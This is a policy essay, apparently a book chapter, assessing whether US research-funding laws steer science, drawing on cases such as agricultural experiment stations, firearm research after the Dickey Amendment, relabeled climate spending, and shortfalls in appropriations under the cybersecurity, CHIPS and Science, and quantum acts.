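The nanotechnology initiative spent heavily on equipment. Making and examining structures a few nanometers wide takes clean rooms and electron microscopes that most laboratories can't afford, so the agencies pay for user facilities, where outside scientists can apply to use the machines. The Department of Energy built five nanoscale research centers at its national laboratories, which scientists can use for free if they intend to publish their results. NSF supports a network of university sites.

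Here, too, the 2003 Act deserves less credit than its timing suggests. The Department of Energy had begun planning its centers before the Act passed. Cornell University opened a national facility for very small structures in 1977 with NSF money, and NSF made it part of a five-university network in the 1990s. NSF replaced that network with a larger one in 2004 and with a third, which had 16 sites, in 2015. Cornell has belonged to all three. The facility's survival through these changes is good evidence that equipment and expert staff last, but rather weak evidence that any particular statute was important.

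The NSF network has reported more than 10,000 users a year, roughly a quarter of them from outside the host universities. These outside users are the clearest sign of new research capacity, since many of them would otherwise have had no access to such tools. The gain is less clear for the hosts' own scientists, because their universities might have bought some of the equipment anyway, in which case federal money partly replaced local money. In its 2020 review of the initiative, the National Academies valued the facilities highly but warned about aging equipment. A clean room also needs money every year for technicians, repairs and replacements, so if a law pays only for construction, someone else has to cover those costs.

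### The agricultural stations

The Hatch Act of 1887 is old enough to show what an institution does over a century, while energy and nanotechnology programs are too young. The Act gave each state $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station, usually at its land-grant college, a public college founded with the proceeds of federal land. Some states already had stations (Connecticut opened the first in 1875), but the Act made them a national system, which still exists.

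*Research Proximity and Productivity* (Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, 2019) uses the openings to estimate the stations' effect on nearby farms. It compares the productivity of land close to a new station with that of land farther away, before and after the station opened. States had generally chosen their college sites years earlier, so the stations did not simply go where farming was about to improve. This makes the comparison much stronger than one between places that sought a station and places that did not.

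Land near a permanent station became more productive. The advantage lasted about 20 years, then declined until it had largely vanished. Kantor and Whalley attribute the decline to the spread of knowledge through cars, telephones and visits from government advisers, which made living near a station matter less. Their method measures only the gap between near and distant farms, so if a station helps every farm in the country equally, the estimate is zero. The total benefit could therefore have grown while the gap shrank, though the shrinking gap doesn't prove that it did.

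Estimates of the total benefit have to use a different method, which relates each state's farm productivity to past research spending there and in other states. Julian Alston and colleagues (2011), in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, estimated average benefits of $21 for every dollar a state spent, or $32 including gains in other states. They also found that the benefits took longer to arrive than many earlier studies had assumed, which matters for judging any new program. These ratios cover public agricultural research and advice generally, so they don't isolate the effect of the Hatch Act, and they depend on assumptions about how long research remains useful. Even so, the stations are the best evidence that a research law can leave behind an institution with large effects.

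Agriculture had advantages that other fields may lack. Farmers in every state wanted the results and could see them in their own fields, which gave the stations lasting support in Congress. The stations also received regular annual funding, so they did not have to win a new grant every few years.

### Firearm research, a case in reverse

If the lasting effect of funding is institutions and trained people, withdrawing it should do lasting damage. Firearm-injury research is one field that lost its funding. In the early 1990s the injury center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded studies of gun injuries. One, led by Arthur Kellermann, linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association then campaigned against the center. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money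 to "advocate or promote gun control". In the same law, Congress took $2.6 million from the center's budget, the amount the center had spent on firearm research the year before, and redirected it to traumatic brain injury.

The amendment did not ban the research, but officials could not be sure which findings Congress would regard as advocacy, and the budget cut strongly suggested that Congress disapproved of it. The CDC stopped nearly all such funding. Congress extended the restriction to the rest of the health department, including NIH, in the 2012 budget.

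David Stark and Nigam Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, used the death tolls of 30 leading causes of death to predict how much federal research money and how many papers each would attract. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence received 1.6 percent of the predicted money and had 4.5 percent of the predicted papers. The Dickey Amendment can't explain the whole shortfall, since falls received even less money relative to deaths, and no law restricted research on them. Papers fell short by less than money did, which makes sense because some researchers continued their work with private or local funds.

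Few people could afford to build a career this way. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician who studies gun violence, estimated in 2013 that no more than a dozen experienced researchers in the country had made it their main subject. A cut of $2.6 million, tiny by federal standards, had helped discourage a generation of potential researchers. Fear probably caused much of that effect, because young scientists had little reason to enter a field that Congress had singled out for punishment.

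In 2018 Congress clarified in report language that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. For fiscal year 2020 it provided $25 million for this research, split equally between the CDC and NIH, and left the Dickey Amendment in place. The new amount was almost ten times the old one, not adjusted for inflation. The numbers of researchers and papers then grew. The University of Michigan opened an institute for firearm injury prevention in 2021, and researchers held a national conference on the subject in 2022.

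It is hard to know how much of this recovery the federal money caused, because California had founded its own research center in 2017, private donors had begun a $20 million grant program in 2018, and gun deaths rose sharply in 2020. NIH had also paid for a research network on children and guns before the dedicated money arrived, so some researchers were ready to apply. The decline is easier to interpret, because Congress cut the money and issued its warning at the same time, and researchers had no obvious scientific reason to leave the subject.

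The evidence on durability is mixed. The subject took more than two decades to regain dedicated federal money, which supports the claim that lost people and expertise are slow to replace. But a single line in an appropriations law undid a federal program that had no separate budget and few organized defenders. ARPA-E, which had a protected budget and gave grants to universities and companies across the country, survived much more direct attempts to abolish it.

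### Drift

An institution can also survive while its work moves away from what Congress intended. The agricultural stations faced this problem within two decades, as farmers' requests for fertilizer tests and practical advice left less time for research. Congress responded with the Adams Act of 1906, which gave the stations additional money restricted to original research.

Congress has loosened ARPA-E's mandate. According to the U.S. Code's record of amendments, the 2020 law changed the agency's purpose from developing "energy technologies" to finding solutions for the department's energy and environmental missions. It also added goals on nuclear waste and the resilience of energy infrastructure. The agency's evaluation once had to recommend whether to continue or terminate it, and the law made that recommendation optional. A wider mandate makes it harder to tell whether an agency has strayed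 from its purpose, and making the recommendation optional gives evaluators less reason to check.

Staffing is another source of drift. The 2026 committee found that ARPA-E had shifted toward hiring people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and away from people with only industry experience. A large majority of its program directors had never worked at a startup. Because the statute gives these directors wide discretion, hiring different people can change what the agency funds without a vote in Congress. The committee recommended a deliberate hiring strategy and performance measures that reward risk.

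Some change of subject is healthy, however. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits technologies at an early stage of improvement, in fields where existing institutions handle new ideas badly. By that standard, ARPA-E should leave solar panels and batteries, the subjects that made its name, once industry can develop them. Leaving them would be consistent with its mandate, and Grist reports that the 2026 committee advised such a shift toward harder problems, including fusion and carbon-free steel.

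The CDC's injury center is an extreme case of drift. It kept its name, staff and most of its budget after 1996, but for more than twenty years it supported very little research on firearms, one of the country's leading causes of injury death.

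## The view that agencies and scientists relabel existing work

Work can also continue unchanged under a new name, the reverse of what happened at the CDC's injury center. Skeptics of research-directive laws think such relabeling is the usual result, and their argument is mostly about cost.

Suppose Congress orders an agency to support research on a subject and report on it every year, but provides no new money. The agency can pay for new work only by cutting something else, and the scientists who lose their grants will complain. Alternatively, its budget staff can list existing programs that touch on the subject. That takes some staff time and gives the agency a total to show Congress. Few outsiders know the programs well enough to object.

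Scientists can also relabel existing work instead of changing what they study. In Myers's model, it is easier for scientists to enter a funding call that resembles their past work. But reviewers judge the resemblance largely from a written proposal, and rewriting a proposal is much easier than retraining a laboratory. The relabeling argument gets weaker as funding grows, because an agency with a large new budget eventually runs out of existing work to relabel.

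### Federal climate spending

Climate change is a good test of whether agencies relabel existing work because Congress has demanded spending totals for decades and auditors have checked them. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 required annual reports on climate science. From 1999, annual appropriations laws also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to report what every agency spent on climate change. This requirement covered only reporting and came with no research money.

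The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Climate Change* (2005) that reported funding rose from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004, an increase of 55 percent after inflation. Most of the increase was in technology to reduce emissions.

The largest one-year jump in technology funding was $918 million, in 2003. About 47 percent of it came from accounts that OMB had not listed under technology the year before, such as NASA research on aircraft emissions. Nearly all the rest came from two Department of Energy accounts, one for nuclear energy and one for fusion, carbon storage and hydrogen. Together they grew from $67 million to $555 million in the year that OMB widened its definitions. So nearly all of the jump came from accounts that were either new to the list or possibly broader than before. The jump made up a third of all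 the growth in reported climate funding since 1993.

GAO couldn't determine how much of this was new money because OMB had not explained whether each new account was a new program, an existing program counted for the first time, or one moved from another category. Officials told the auditors that the additions included both new and existing programs, and that nuclear programs were added because the Bush administration, unlike its predecessor, saw them as a key part of its climate work. The 47 percent is therefore not an estimate of relabeling, which could account for a small part of the increase or nearly all of it.

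Some of the additions were only loosely related to climate. OMB counted $2 million from a program against illegal drugs in the Andes, on the grounds that reducing coca production in Peru helps to store carbon. Until 2001, OMB separated programs mainly about climate from those with another main purpose, such as grants to weatherize low-income homes, but it then dropped the distinction. Officials had a plausible excuse for the inconsistencies, since they had 45 days to produce each of the latest reports, relied on quick estimates from the agencies, and did not have to keep the same format from year to year.

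Reported funding for climate science, the subject of the 1990 Act, grew by only 9 percent after inflation over the same eleven years, while funding for technology grew by 143 percent. This fits the relabeling view, since the most loosely defined category grew the most. But the government may also have cared more about technology.

A later review, GAO's *Climate Change* (2018), examined the budget documents of six agencies that accounted for 89 percent of reported climate funding in 2014. It found that climate change was the main purpose of only 18 of their 533 programs. Those 18 programs were due to receive $632 million in 2017, about 6 percent of the climate funding that OMB reported for the six agencies. Another 331 programs developed clean energy technology, mostly for other reasons, such as lowering energy costs or reducing dependence on foreign fuel. A further 137 did research with several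 uses, including weather forecasting.

The trend is more informative than the 6 percent figure. Reported climate funding across the government rose by $4.4 billion between 2010 and 2017. The auditors' figures for the 18 programs add up to an increase of $95 million, about 2 percent of the government-wide rise, and the programs received less in 2016 than in 2010. This comparison is rough because the $4.4 billion includes agencies outside the review and the 2017 figures are proposed budgets.

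But a program with several purposes has not necessarily been relabeled. Research on wind power can reduce emissions whatever its official purpose, and Congress may have given it more money because of climate change. The auditors found no program at NSF with climate as its main purpose, although NSF supports climate research through broader programs. The 6 percent figure probably understates the amount of climate research, and the headline total overstates how much the government spent because of climate change.

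Agencies also leave relevant spending out of their reports. OMB staff told GAO that an agency might build a sea wall higher because of rising seas without recording the extra cost as climate spending. In a 2020 review of foreign aid, GAO found that some overseas missions did not report farming programs that indirectly helped people adapt to climate change. Agencies had also interpreted OMB's reporting methods inconsistently, according to a questionnaire in GAO's 2011 review. A crosscut can therefore overstate or understate spending, and its growth is a poor measure of what a law achieved.

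### How scientists respond to a call

A scientist can respond to a funder's priorities by rewording a proposal, adding a side project, or changing the laboratory's whole agenda. Any of these changes can produce an abstract that matches the call for proposals, so researchers have interviewed scientists to try to tell them apart.

*Professional Autonomy in English and Dutch universities* (Leisyte 2008) draws on 32 interviews held in 2005 with members of eight research units, half in biotechnology and half in medieval history. Leisyte chose both stronger and weaker units. Nearly all of them reported changing their wording. An English biotechnologist said of adjusting a theme to suit a funder, "you put a different spin on it". A Dutch professor said that once European Union programs focused on health, scientists whose bacteria had little to do with health had to find a connection. A Dutch postdoctoral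 historian said that after the award, "I get all the freedom I want".

A side project does change what a researcher works on, but only to a limited extent. A junior historian in England won a grant for a subject related to his research but not central to it. He expected to spend two or three years on the subject and would have preferred to work on something else.

Two of the eight units, both English and with weaker reputations, compromised on their main topics. The biotechnology unit lost a long-standing grant for basic research, and the university brought in a new leader to change its direction. In the history unit, junior researchers in particular saw little chance of winning money for their traditional subjects. Leisyte attributes the change to the units' heavy dependence on outside money that they weren't sure of getting. The other six had more secure reputations or funding and kept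 their preferred topics.

These results support the relabeling view, but they also point to a kind of steering that scientists may not notice. One English historian described having four or five equally good projects in mind and proposing the one most likely to win funding. The funder changed what the historian studied, but because the idea was the historian's own, a scientist in this position could honestly say that funders don't set the agenda.

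Scientists also value their independence, which gives them a reason to overstate how much they have kept. But admitting to spin is mildly embarrassing, so their reports of changing their wording are probably true. The sample is small, European and about two decades old.

Other interview studies find a similar mixture. Morris and Rip (2006), in *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system*, describe how British life scientists soften the impact of policy with their own strategies and compromises. Leišytė, Enders and de Boer (2010), in *Mediating Problem Choice*, argue that academics' interests and social norms mediate the effects of outside steering. But Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, finds that experimental physicists at Australian and German universities adapted to their funding in ways that affected the quality and innovativeness of their research. Their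 strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest.

*Governing Science*, a review of this literature by Gläser and Laudel, concludes that relabeling existing work is common but that targeted funding also increases research on the intended subjects. It cites a comparison by Leydesdorff and Gauthier (1996) that helps explain when each happens. Dutch scientists used national priority programs to expand research in the chosen areas, while Canadian scientists used them as another source of money for what they were already doing. Dutch universities had more unrestricted funding, so their scientists could continue existing work and add something new, whereas the Canadians needed the priority money to keep their laboratories running.

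This suggests that a research law will produce more relabeling when ordinary grants are scarce. If American scientists expect their regular applications to fail, they can use a new call for proposals to keep their current projects going. Scarcity can also lead scientists to change their research, as in the two English units, but relabeling is easier, so they change only after they run out of ways to fund what they already do.

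Researchers also often start new projects with money from grants for something else, because panels favor proposals close to an applicant's past work. Gläser and Laudel call this bootlegging. The Good Science Project quotes Richard Muller, who wrote in *Science* in 1980 that funders rarely support a proposal until its author has already done much of the work. His group used spare grant money to try out new ideas. A grant can therefore describe research that is partly finished and pay for research that it doesn't mention. An auditor who compares only the grant's title with the call would misjudge what the money paid for.

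### Nanotechnology as a label

Nanotechnology is what sociologists of science call an umbrella term, one with an unclear scope that helps scientists win support for work they can't yet describe precisely. *A Map of the Nanoworld*, an essay from 2005, observed that university research follows funding and that nanotechnology was "suddenly everywhere" in scientific circles. Bensaude-Vincent's study of materials science, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which Gläser and Laudel cite, found that researchers in these fields remained strongly grounded in their original disciplines.

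Uses of the label are also hard to count. *Coping with the delineation of emerging fields* (2019) describes a database search for nanotechnology papers. The search includes a long list of names such as *Nanotyrannus*, a dinosaur, and *Nanovirus*, a group of plant viruses, presumably to exclude them. It also has to find terms such as "immunonanogold", where the prefix is in the middle of the word. A careful search can exclude unrelated names, but it can't detect that a chemist has started to call fine particles nanoparticles, because the new term may be accurate.

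### Telling new words from new work

The text scores behind much of the evidence on steering have the same weakness, and the extra weight they give rare topics makes it worse. In the Lin and Wilbur method, a shared topic with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 adds about 100 times as much to the score as one with a frequency of 1 in 100, all else equal.

A funder's new label tends to be rare in older papers, so adding it to an abstract can raise the score more than changing an experiment and describing it in ordinary words. The score can also miss real change, because a scientist who uses familiar terms for a new problem may write a paper that is worded much like earlier ones.

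One inexpensive test is to delete the label and other terms specific to the call, then calculate the score again. If most of the increase disappears, the change was probably in the vocabulary. Other checks use evidence that is harder to alter than an abstract:

| Evidence | If only the wording changed | If the scientist took up a side project | If the agenda changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Same experiments | New experiments in a few papers | New experiments in most papers |
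| Equipment | Same instruments and facilities | Occasional use of new ones | Regular use of new ones |
| Coauthors | Same collaborators | One or two specialists | A lasting group from the new field |
| Citations | New references mainly in introductions | Some citations from the new field | Many citations to and from the new field |
| After the grant | Wording follows the next call | Project usually ends | Work continues with other money |

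The methods sections of papers are probably the best place to start checking whether work has only been relabeled. A ceramics laboratory will report charging and discharging cells if it has moved into batteries, but not if it has only changed its introductions. One of Leisyte's English biotechnologists described moving PhD students from structural work toward biochemistry, a change readers could see in the group's methods sections whatever words its proposals used.

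Citations need more careful interpretation because a scientist can quickly add references to the new field. Citations from that field are better evidence, since they depend on other people finding the work useful. Submission dates also help, because a grant is unlikely to have caused the research in a paper sent to a journal a month after the award.

None of these checks works for everyone. A theorist can change subjects without new equipment, and a laboratory can buy a new microscope to continue an old project. But the checks fail for different reasons, so agreement among several of them would be strong evidence. Popp and colleagues' finding that energy researchers' papers moved toward their grant topics would be more convincing if the grant winners also gained coauthors and citations in those fields. Spending totals can be checked by reading the project descriptions, which is how auditors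 found misclassified nanotechnology projects.

### When relabeling helps

One good reply from defenders of research laws is that a shared name can be useful even if nobody's work changes at first. Scientists working on related problems may publish in different journals and never meet. A common heading gives them meetings, calls for proposals and a way to find each other. The agencies behind the 18 climate programs work together through the U.S. Global Change Research Program, and GAO found no sign of overlap among the programs.

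A label can also create obligations. The sociologist Arie Rip described a cycle in which scientists make promises to win funding, and funders then expect the promised results. A laboratory that has called its existing work nanotechnology for ten years may have to start doing nanotechnology research. Still, Gläser and Laudel warn that umbrella terms can suggest an integrated effort where none exists. A label is more likely to help when it comes with meetings, shared data or equipment than when it appears only in a budget table.

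The other reply is that research often leads to results its funder did not plan. Coburn, Yaqub, Ràfols and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, examined 337,573 pairs of a grant and a resulting publication from the world's largest biomedical funders. The grants targeted four diseases, but most of the pairs had a publication about a different disease from the grant. The frequency and direction of this spillover differed between well-funded and little-funded diseases.

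Counting every off-topic paper as evidence of relabeling would wrongly accuse many honest scientists, because a study of one infection may reveal something about the immune system that matters more for another. But scientists who named the funded disease in their proposals while intending to study a different one would produce the same pattern, so the counts can't distinguish the two cases. Reading the grant's original aims can at least partly distinguish them, because a paper that follows from those aims is spillover even if it is about another disease.

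Spillover doesn't show that mandates steer research, however, because legislators who want more knowledge about one disease may get useful science and still not get much of what they asked for. Coburn and colleagues conclude that spending more on neglected diseases is necessary but may not be enough to match research to health needs. Funders may also need to change more than the subject of their calls for proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* advises those who want to redirect research to consider what influences scientists while a project is under way.

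### NIH's automated categories

NIH has a partial remedy for relabeling by agencies. Its institutes once used their own methods to count spending on each disease, which made the totals hard to compare. In the NIH Reform Act of 2006, Congress ordered a uniform electronic system for coding grants. NIH first used the system, called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization, to report its spending for 2008.

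NIH experts define each category with a list of weighted terms. Software compares every funded project's description with the list and adds the project to the category if it matches closely enough. The same definition applies to every institute, so a budget officer can't simply add an old program to this year's total. NIH also publishes the projects behind each total, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. A project can count in full toward several categories, so the categories add up to more than NIH's budget.

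OMB could have prevented much of the confusion in the climate reports by applying each new definition to earlier years and showing how much of the growth remained. But even a consistent definition can't show whether scientists would have done the same project without the law.

The system does less to prevent relabeling by scientists, because it classifies grants using the descriptions they write. A scientist who adds a disease's name and a few related terms to an application can move the whole grant into that disease's total. The system also classifies the projects NIH funds rather than the resulting papers, which are often about another disease.

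## Whether the authorized money arrives

The arguments for steering and for lasting institutions both assume that a research law brings money. Scientists can't change topics for grants that nobody funds, and an agency can't buy microscopes with an authorization alone. But an agency can still relabel existing work without new money, because it has to report something to Congress. A shortfall therefore weakens the case for these laws much more than the skeptics' case.

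### The cybersecurity law of 2002

In February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, the House voted 400 to 12 for a bill to fund computer security research, according to Route Fifty's *House OKs bill to pump $880 million into cybersecurity R&D* (2002). The President signed the final law, U.S. Congress' *Cyber Security Research and Development Act*, that November. It authorized $903 million over five years for NSF and NIST. NSF's authorization for research grants, university centers and student training was $78 million for 2003, rising to $142 million for 2007. The field needed people, as NSF estimated that only about seven students a year were earning doctorates in it.

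Six months later, the House Committee on Science, which was behind the law, held a hearing to ask the agencies what had happened. According to the hearing's charter, in *Cyber Security Research and Development* (2003), NSF received $28 million for security research in 2003, against $47 million authorized. For 2004, the President requested $35 million, against $64 million authorized. NIST could not start its main new program, which was to fund research partnerships between universities and companies. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said agencies had "neither sought nor set aside adequate funding" for the law.

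Later figures are higher but hard to compare. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, counted $58 million of NSF research on security in 2004, far above the $35 million request. NSF may have moved money into security research during the year, or the panel may have counted projects that the House committee left out. Even by the panel's higher count, NSF and NIST together spent about $86 million on cybersecurity that year, 54 percent of what the law authorized for them. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) concluded that appropriations never matched the authorized levels.

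Lack of interest among scientists does not explain the shortfall. NSF's main security competition, Cyber Trust, received 390 proposals in 2004 and funded 32, for $31 million. Reviewers judged at least a quarter of the proposals worth supporting, so at least 65 of those went unfunded. NSF expected to have $30 million for the program in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *NSF has less R&D money under new budget* (2004), while the authorized sum for security research rose to $82 million.

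Meanwhile DARPA, which the law did not cover, reduced its security program from about $90 million in 2000 to $30 million in 2003, partly because it was moving toward classified work. That cut was more than twice what NSF spent on security research in 2003. Federal support for open security research may well have fallen as Congress voted to expand it.

### NSF under the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidizing semiconductor factories, also authorized NSF's budget to more than double in five years. The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), except for the 2026 appropriation, which comes from Cummings's *NSF Lands $8.75B as Congress Rejects Trump's Proposed 57% Slash* (2026). The last column compares the growth NSF received with the growth Congress authorized, both measured from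 NSF's 2022 appropriation of $8.84 billion.

| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ millions) | Appropriated ($ millions) | Share of authorized sum | Share of authorized growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,897 | 9,877 | 83% | 34% |
| 2024 | 15,647 | 9,060 | 58% | 3% |
| 2025 | 16,707 | 9,060 | 54% | 3% |
| 2026 | 17,832 | 8,750 | 49% | None |

Over the four years, NSF received 59 percent of the authorized money but only about 5 percent of the authorized growth. The first figure overstates the law's effect because the authorized sums covered NSF's whole existing budget, so most of that money would have come without the law.

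Nearly all the growth came from a one-time supplement of about $1 billion in 2023. Excluding the supplement, NSF's 2023 appropriation was nearly the same as in 2022. The American Physical Society (APS) credits the act with some influence, noting that almost half of the supplement went to regional technology hubs that the act had authorized.

NSF fell further short of its authorized funding than the other agencies in the act. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* puts the 2023 appropriation for NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy's Office of Science at $19.6 billion, compared with the $22.4 billion authorized. By 2024 the gap had grown to about $7.5 billion, according to the Association of American Universities' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. NSF accounted for $6.6 billion of it.

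The Federation of American Scientists' *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* attributes the shortfall partly to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a 2023 law that limited federal spending. But NSF's appropriations also fell short before that law. Congress authorized large increases in 2002, and again in the COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010, and appropriated less than the authorized amount in every year those laws covered. Under the 2002 law, the share of the authorized amount that Congress appropriated fell from 96 percent in the first year to 60 percent in the fifth, because authorizations kept rising while appropriations barely changed. From 1998 to 2000, when Congress authorized roughly what the President requested, NSF received between 97 and 101 percent of the authorized amount each year.

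A small part of the CHIPS and Science Act appropriated $200 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF) over five years for training semiconductor workers, so that money didn't depend on later votes. NSF's budget lists the $50 million due for 2026. Legislators who care more about certainty than about the headline figure could do the same, although such a provision is harder to pass because the money counts as spending.

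### Why quantum research did better

The National Quantum Initiative Act, which became law in December 2018, supports research that uses quantum physics to compute, measure and communicate. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024) reports federal spending on such research of $456 million in 2019, $690 million in 2020, $851 million in 2021 and $1,041 million in 2022.

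These totals can't be compared directly with the authorized sums because they include the Department of Defense and NASA, while the act authorized money only for NIST, NSF and the Department of Energy. The totals are also revised later. The Congressional Research Service's *Quantum Computing* gives $918 million for 2022, the amount enacted at the time, and the later total is 13 percent higher.

The Department of Energy's research centers allow a cleaner comparison. The act authorized up to $625 million for them over five years, and the department committed $575 million, or 92 percent, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Washington policy institute CSIS.

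Timing doesn't explain why the quantum act succeeded. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, so a law signed in the autumn comes after agencies have planned their next budget. That hurt the cybersecurity law, which passed when Congress had not finished the 2003 appropriations, as Computing Research News' *NSF and Cyber Security Bills Pass as Congress Adjourns* (2003) noted. But the President signed the quantum act even later in the year. A late signature can delay the first money, and ARPA-E waited two years for its first funding, but a late signature doesn't explain a five-year shortfall.

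When Congress misses its deadline for funding agencies, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps them at last year's funding level and typically forbids new activities. Existing research can continue, but a program that exists only in a new law has to wait.

The agencies' own commitment seems to have mattered most. They had coordinated their quantum research through White House reports in 2009 and 2016, and three months before the law passed, NIST signed an agreement connected with the planned industry consortium. In cybersecurity, the agencies did not ask for the money. The new Department of Homeland Security planned to spend less than 1 percent of its $803 million science budget on it, and the White House had just abolished the board that wrote its cybersecurity strategy.

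The quantum act also authorized only $50 million a year for NSF centers, about 0.6 percent of the agency's budget, to come from sums appropriated to the agency anyway. A committed agency can find that much without a larger appropriation. But a small authorization isn't enough by itself to secure the money, since the cybersecurity law authorized only about 1.5 percent of NSF's 2003 budget.

Supporters and foreign rivalry probably helped too, though the evidence for them is weaker. NIST's quantum consortium has more than 250 member organizations, a base of support that cybersecurity research lacked in 2003. But the universities and scientific societies behind the CHIPS and Science Act were at least as well organized, and they publicized its shortfall every year without closing it. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's charter for *Advancing American Leadership in Quantum Technology*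 (2023) stresses China's plan to surpass the United States by 2030 and its estimated $15.3 billion in quantum funding. But concern about foreign competition also motivated the NSF laws whose funding fell short. Such concern seems to help more with passing an authorization than with securing the appropriation.

Quantum spending stopped growing at about the time the act's main programs expired, in September 2023. Agencies reported $1,036 million for that year, and the council lists $1,006 million for 2024 and a request of $998 million for 2025. But the 2018 act still influenced appropriators in 2025, when the Senate Appropriations Committee cited it in directing NSF to spend $50 million on its quantum centers.

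### The federal research budget in 2026

For 2026, President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 57 percent. Congress rejected most of that cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.0 billion and the House committee proposed $7.0 billion. The final law, signed in January 2026, provided $8.75 billion, which was 3.4 percent below 2025 and less than half the authorized level.

The request would also have raised spending on AI by 3.1 percent, to $655 million, and on quantum research by 0.4 percent, to $231 million, while cutting NSF's total budget. If the two categories don't overlap, everything else at NSF would have shrunk by 63 percent. The directorate that funds most of NSF's computer science would have lost 65 percent, leaving it $346 million. Because that is much less than the agency's AI total, much of the money labeled AI would have had to come from other parts of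 NSF, whose staff would have had a strong incentive to describe their projects as AI.

The outlook for 2027 is worse. The CHIPS and Science Act authorizes $18.9 billion for NSF that year, the last year of the authorization. But in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee that total federal research funding would decline in 2027. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he also promised $5 billion for AI, drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. That money would help scientists use AI in their own research rather than make AI safe.

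An appropriation no longer guarantees that the money reaches scientists, either. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending for 2026. He said he didn't know the details. In 2025 the President canceled $234 million that Congress had provided for NSF construction, saying it was not a true emergency expense. NSF also reportedly lost a third of its staff between January and July of that year, leaving fewer people to run a new competition even if Congress pays for one. When an administration withholds funds, the ratio of appropriated to authorized money overstates the share that laboratories receive.

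### What a law can do without new money

Congress can still direct an agency's existing budget. The quantum act did this by stating how much NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy could spend on the subject from their regular appropriations. The cybersecurity law made NSF the lead agency for research in that area, which gave its director a reason to defend the subject when other programs competed for the same money.

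Congress can also require a plan and a public account of spending. The quantum act called for a ten-year plan and an annual spending report, and it set up a coordination office inside the White House. The council's figures show no separate budget for the office, because agencies lend it their staff. This is a cheap way to get officials from different agencies to work together, but an agency can recall its staff when it has other priorities. A plan may matter most when it lists projects that scientists have already thought through, so that an agency is ready to fund them when Congress appropriates the money.

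When a budget is flat, giving one subject more means giving another less. In 2005 the President's advisers recommended $90 million a year more for NSF's security research but warned against taking it from other computer science, where NSF was funding only 16 percent of proposals. At the average size of a Cyber Trust award, $90 million would pay for about 90 grants. The advisers argued that some of the grants lost elsewhere would have helped security anyway, because encryption depends on theoretical computer science and better software engineering removes bugs that attackers exploit.

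More recently, the CHIPS and Science Act authorized $3.35 billion in 2024 funding for NSF's new technology directorate, which received $618 million, or 18 percent. That was still a large new expense in a budget that was barely growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* calculates that the rest of NSF's core research lost over $300 million in purchasing power between 2021 and 2023. Inflation caused part of that loss, so the figure is an upper limit on what the directorate displaced.

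Displaced research is easy to miss because nobody reports the grants an agency didn't make. The accounting rule also leaves it out, since money moved from software engineering to AI safety counts as additional AI safety research even though total research has not grown.

### A range for estimates

The table gives the share of the authorized money that arrived under each law. The COMPETES figures leave out a one-time $3 billion from the 2009 stimulus.

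| Law | Sums compared | Share provided | First year to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (2002) | NSF and NIST programs, 2004 | 54% | One year only |
| NSF authorization (2002) | Whole agency, 2003–07 | 74% | 96% to 60% |
| Nanotechnology (2003) | Five agencies, 2005–08 | 79% | 83% to 75% |
| COMPETES Acts (2007, 2010) | Whole agency, 2008–13 | 88% | 93% to 83% |
| Quantum (2018) | Energy Department centers, five years | 92% | Not reported by year |
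| CHIPS and Science (2022) | NSF as a whole, 2023–26 | 59% | 83% to 49% |

For a law on a single subject, a reasonable range for the share of authorized money that arrives is 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.7 as a middle value. The high end fits a small sum for work that an agency already wants to do. The low end fits a program that the agency didn't request, or the later years of a law whose authorized sums rise steeply. A new grant program can also get nothing, as NIST's university partnerships did, so an estimate for one should include a real chance of zero.

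## Whether established scientists switch or newcomers enter

A research law can add people to a field by drawing scientists from other fields or by attracting students who then build their careers there. Congress rarely specifies which it wants, but the two routes differ in cost and speed.

### The price of a change of direction

Myers used NIH records from 2002 to 2009 to estimate how much money it takes to get established scientists to switch. The analysis of who applies in *The Elasticity of Science* covers 453 calls issued between 2006 and 2009, all of which reserved money. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, describes the typical award as $2 million to $3 million over four years. These calls did not appear to go to subjects that were already fashionable, according to Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024). That makes them a cleaner test than diseases Congress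 may have named because research on them was growing quickly.

The results are in standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. If scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 10 and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds fall between 20 and 40.

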